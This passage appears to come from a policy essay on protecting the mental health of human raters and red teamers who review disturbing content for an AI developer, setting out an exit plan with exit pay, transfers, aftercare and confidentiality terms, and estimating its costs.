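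Unions can seek protection before anyone becomes ill. UNI Global Union's protocol, for example, demands an end to productivity targets on the most disturbing content. Such a protocol binds a company only if the company accepts it, such as in a collective agreement or in its contract with a vendor. A developer that supports the demand should write it into the vendor's contract and let raters or their union enforce it.

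### An exit plan for the extended project

The developer should give raters the exit plan before they agree to the extra 26 weeks, because someone who is already ill is in a poor position to negotiate. It could promise four things:

| Promise | Terms |
|---|---|
| Paid withdrawal | Raters earn one hour of exit pay for every ten hours worked, up to 40 hours, and receive it whenever they leave |
| Transfer without penalty | Raters can move to milder work with the same hours and pay for the rest of the 26 weeks |
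| Care after leaving | Raters can have 12 sessions with an outside clinician, starting at any time within two years |
| Freedom to speak | Raters can tell a clinician or lawyer anything about the work, and can tell anyone how it affected them |

Exit pay gives raters who stop suddenly some time to find other work. It builds up gradually, because a flat payment of two weeks' wages would tempt people to join and quit at once. Raters receive it whether they complete all 26 weeks or leave early, and those who leave early don't have to be ill to qualify.

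Raters who move to milder work must keep any extra pay they received for distressing work, and moving must not affect their references or access to later projects. If the developer has milder work for only five raters and eight ask to move, the other three should receive their normal pay while they wait.

Care has to continue after the job ends because, as Spence and DeMarco point out, symptoms of secondary trauma may not appear immediately. A rater should not have to prove that the work caused the symptoms before seeing a clinician. The money for treatment also has to remain available after a vendor's contract, such as Sama's with Meta, ends, so the developer should put it in a separate fund that neither company can take back.

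Pendse and colleagues suggest that confidentiality agreements may not cover red teamers' emotional experiences, even if they cover the weaknesses red teamers find. A frightened rater shouldn't have to work out what is covered, so the agreement could say, "You may tell a doctor, therapist or lawyer anything you saw or did in this job. You may tell anyone how it made you feel." The clinician's duty of confidentiality protects the developer's secrets.

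Wages for the 26 weeks come to $374,400. Exit pay adds $28,800 if all 40 raters earn the maximum. Treatment adds $12,000 if ten of them use all 12 sessions at an assumed $100 each. Together, exit pay and treatment would cost about 11% of wages. A developer that can't afford this should shorten the project or employ fewer raters.

Three months after each departure, the outside clinician could ask former raters how they are and tell the developer only the total number with symptoms. Suppose ten of the 40 raters leave early and six of them report serious symptoms, compared with three of the 30 who stay. The overall rate is 22.5%, but a developer that surveyed only current raters would find 10% and might see no reason to lower the exposure limit.
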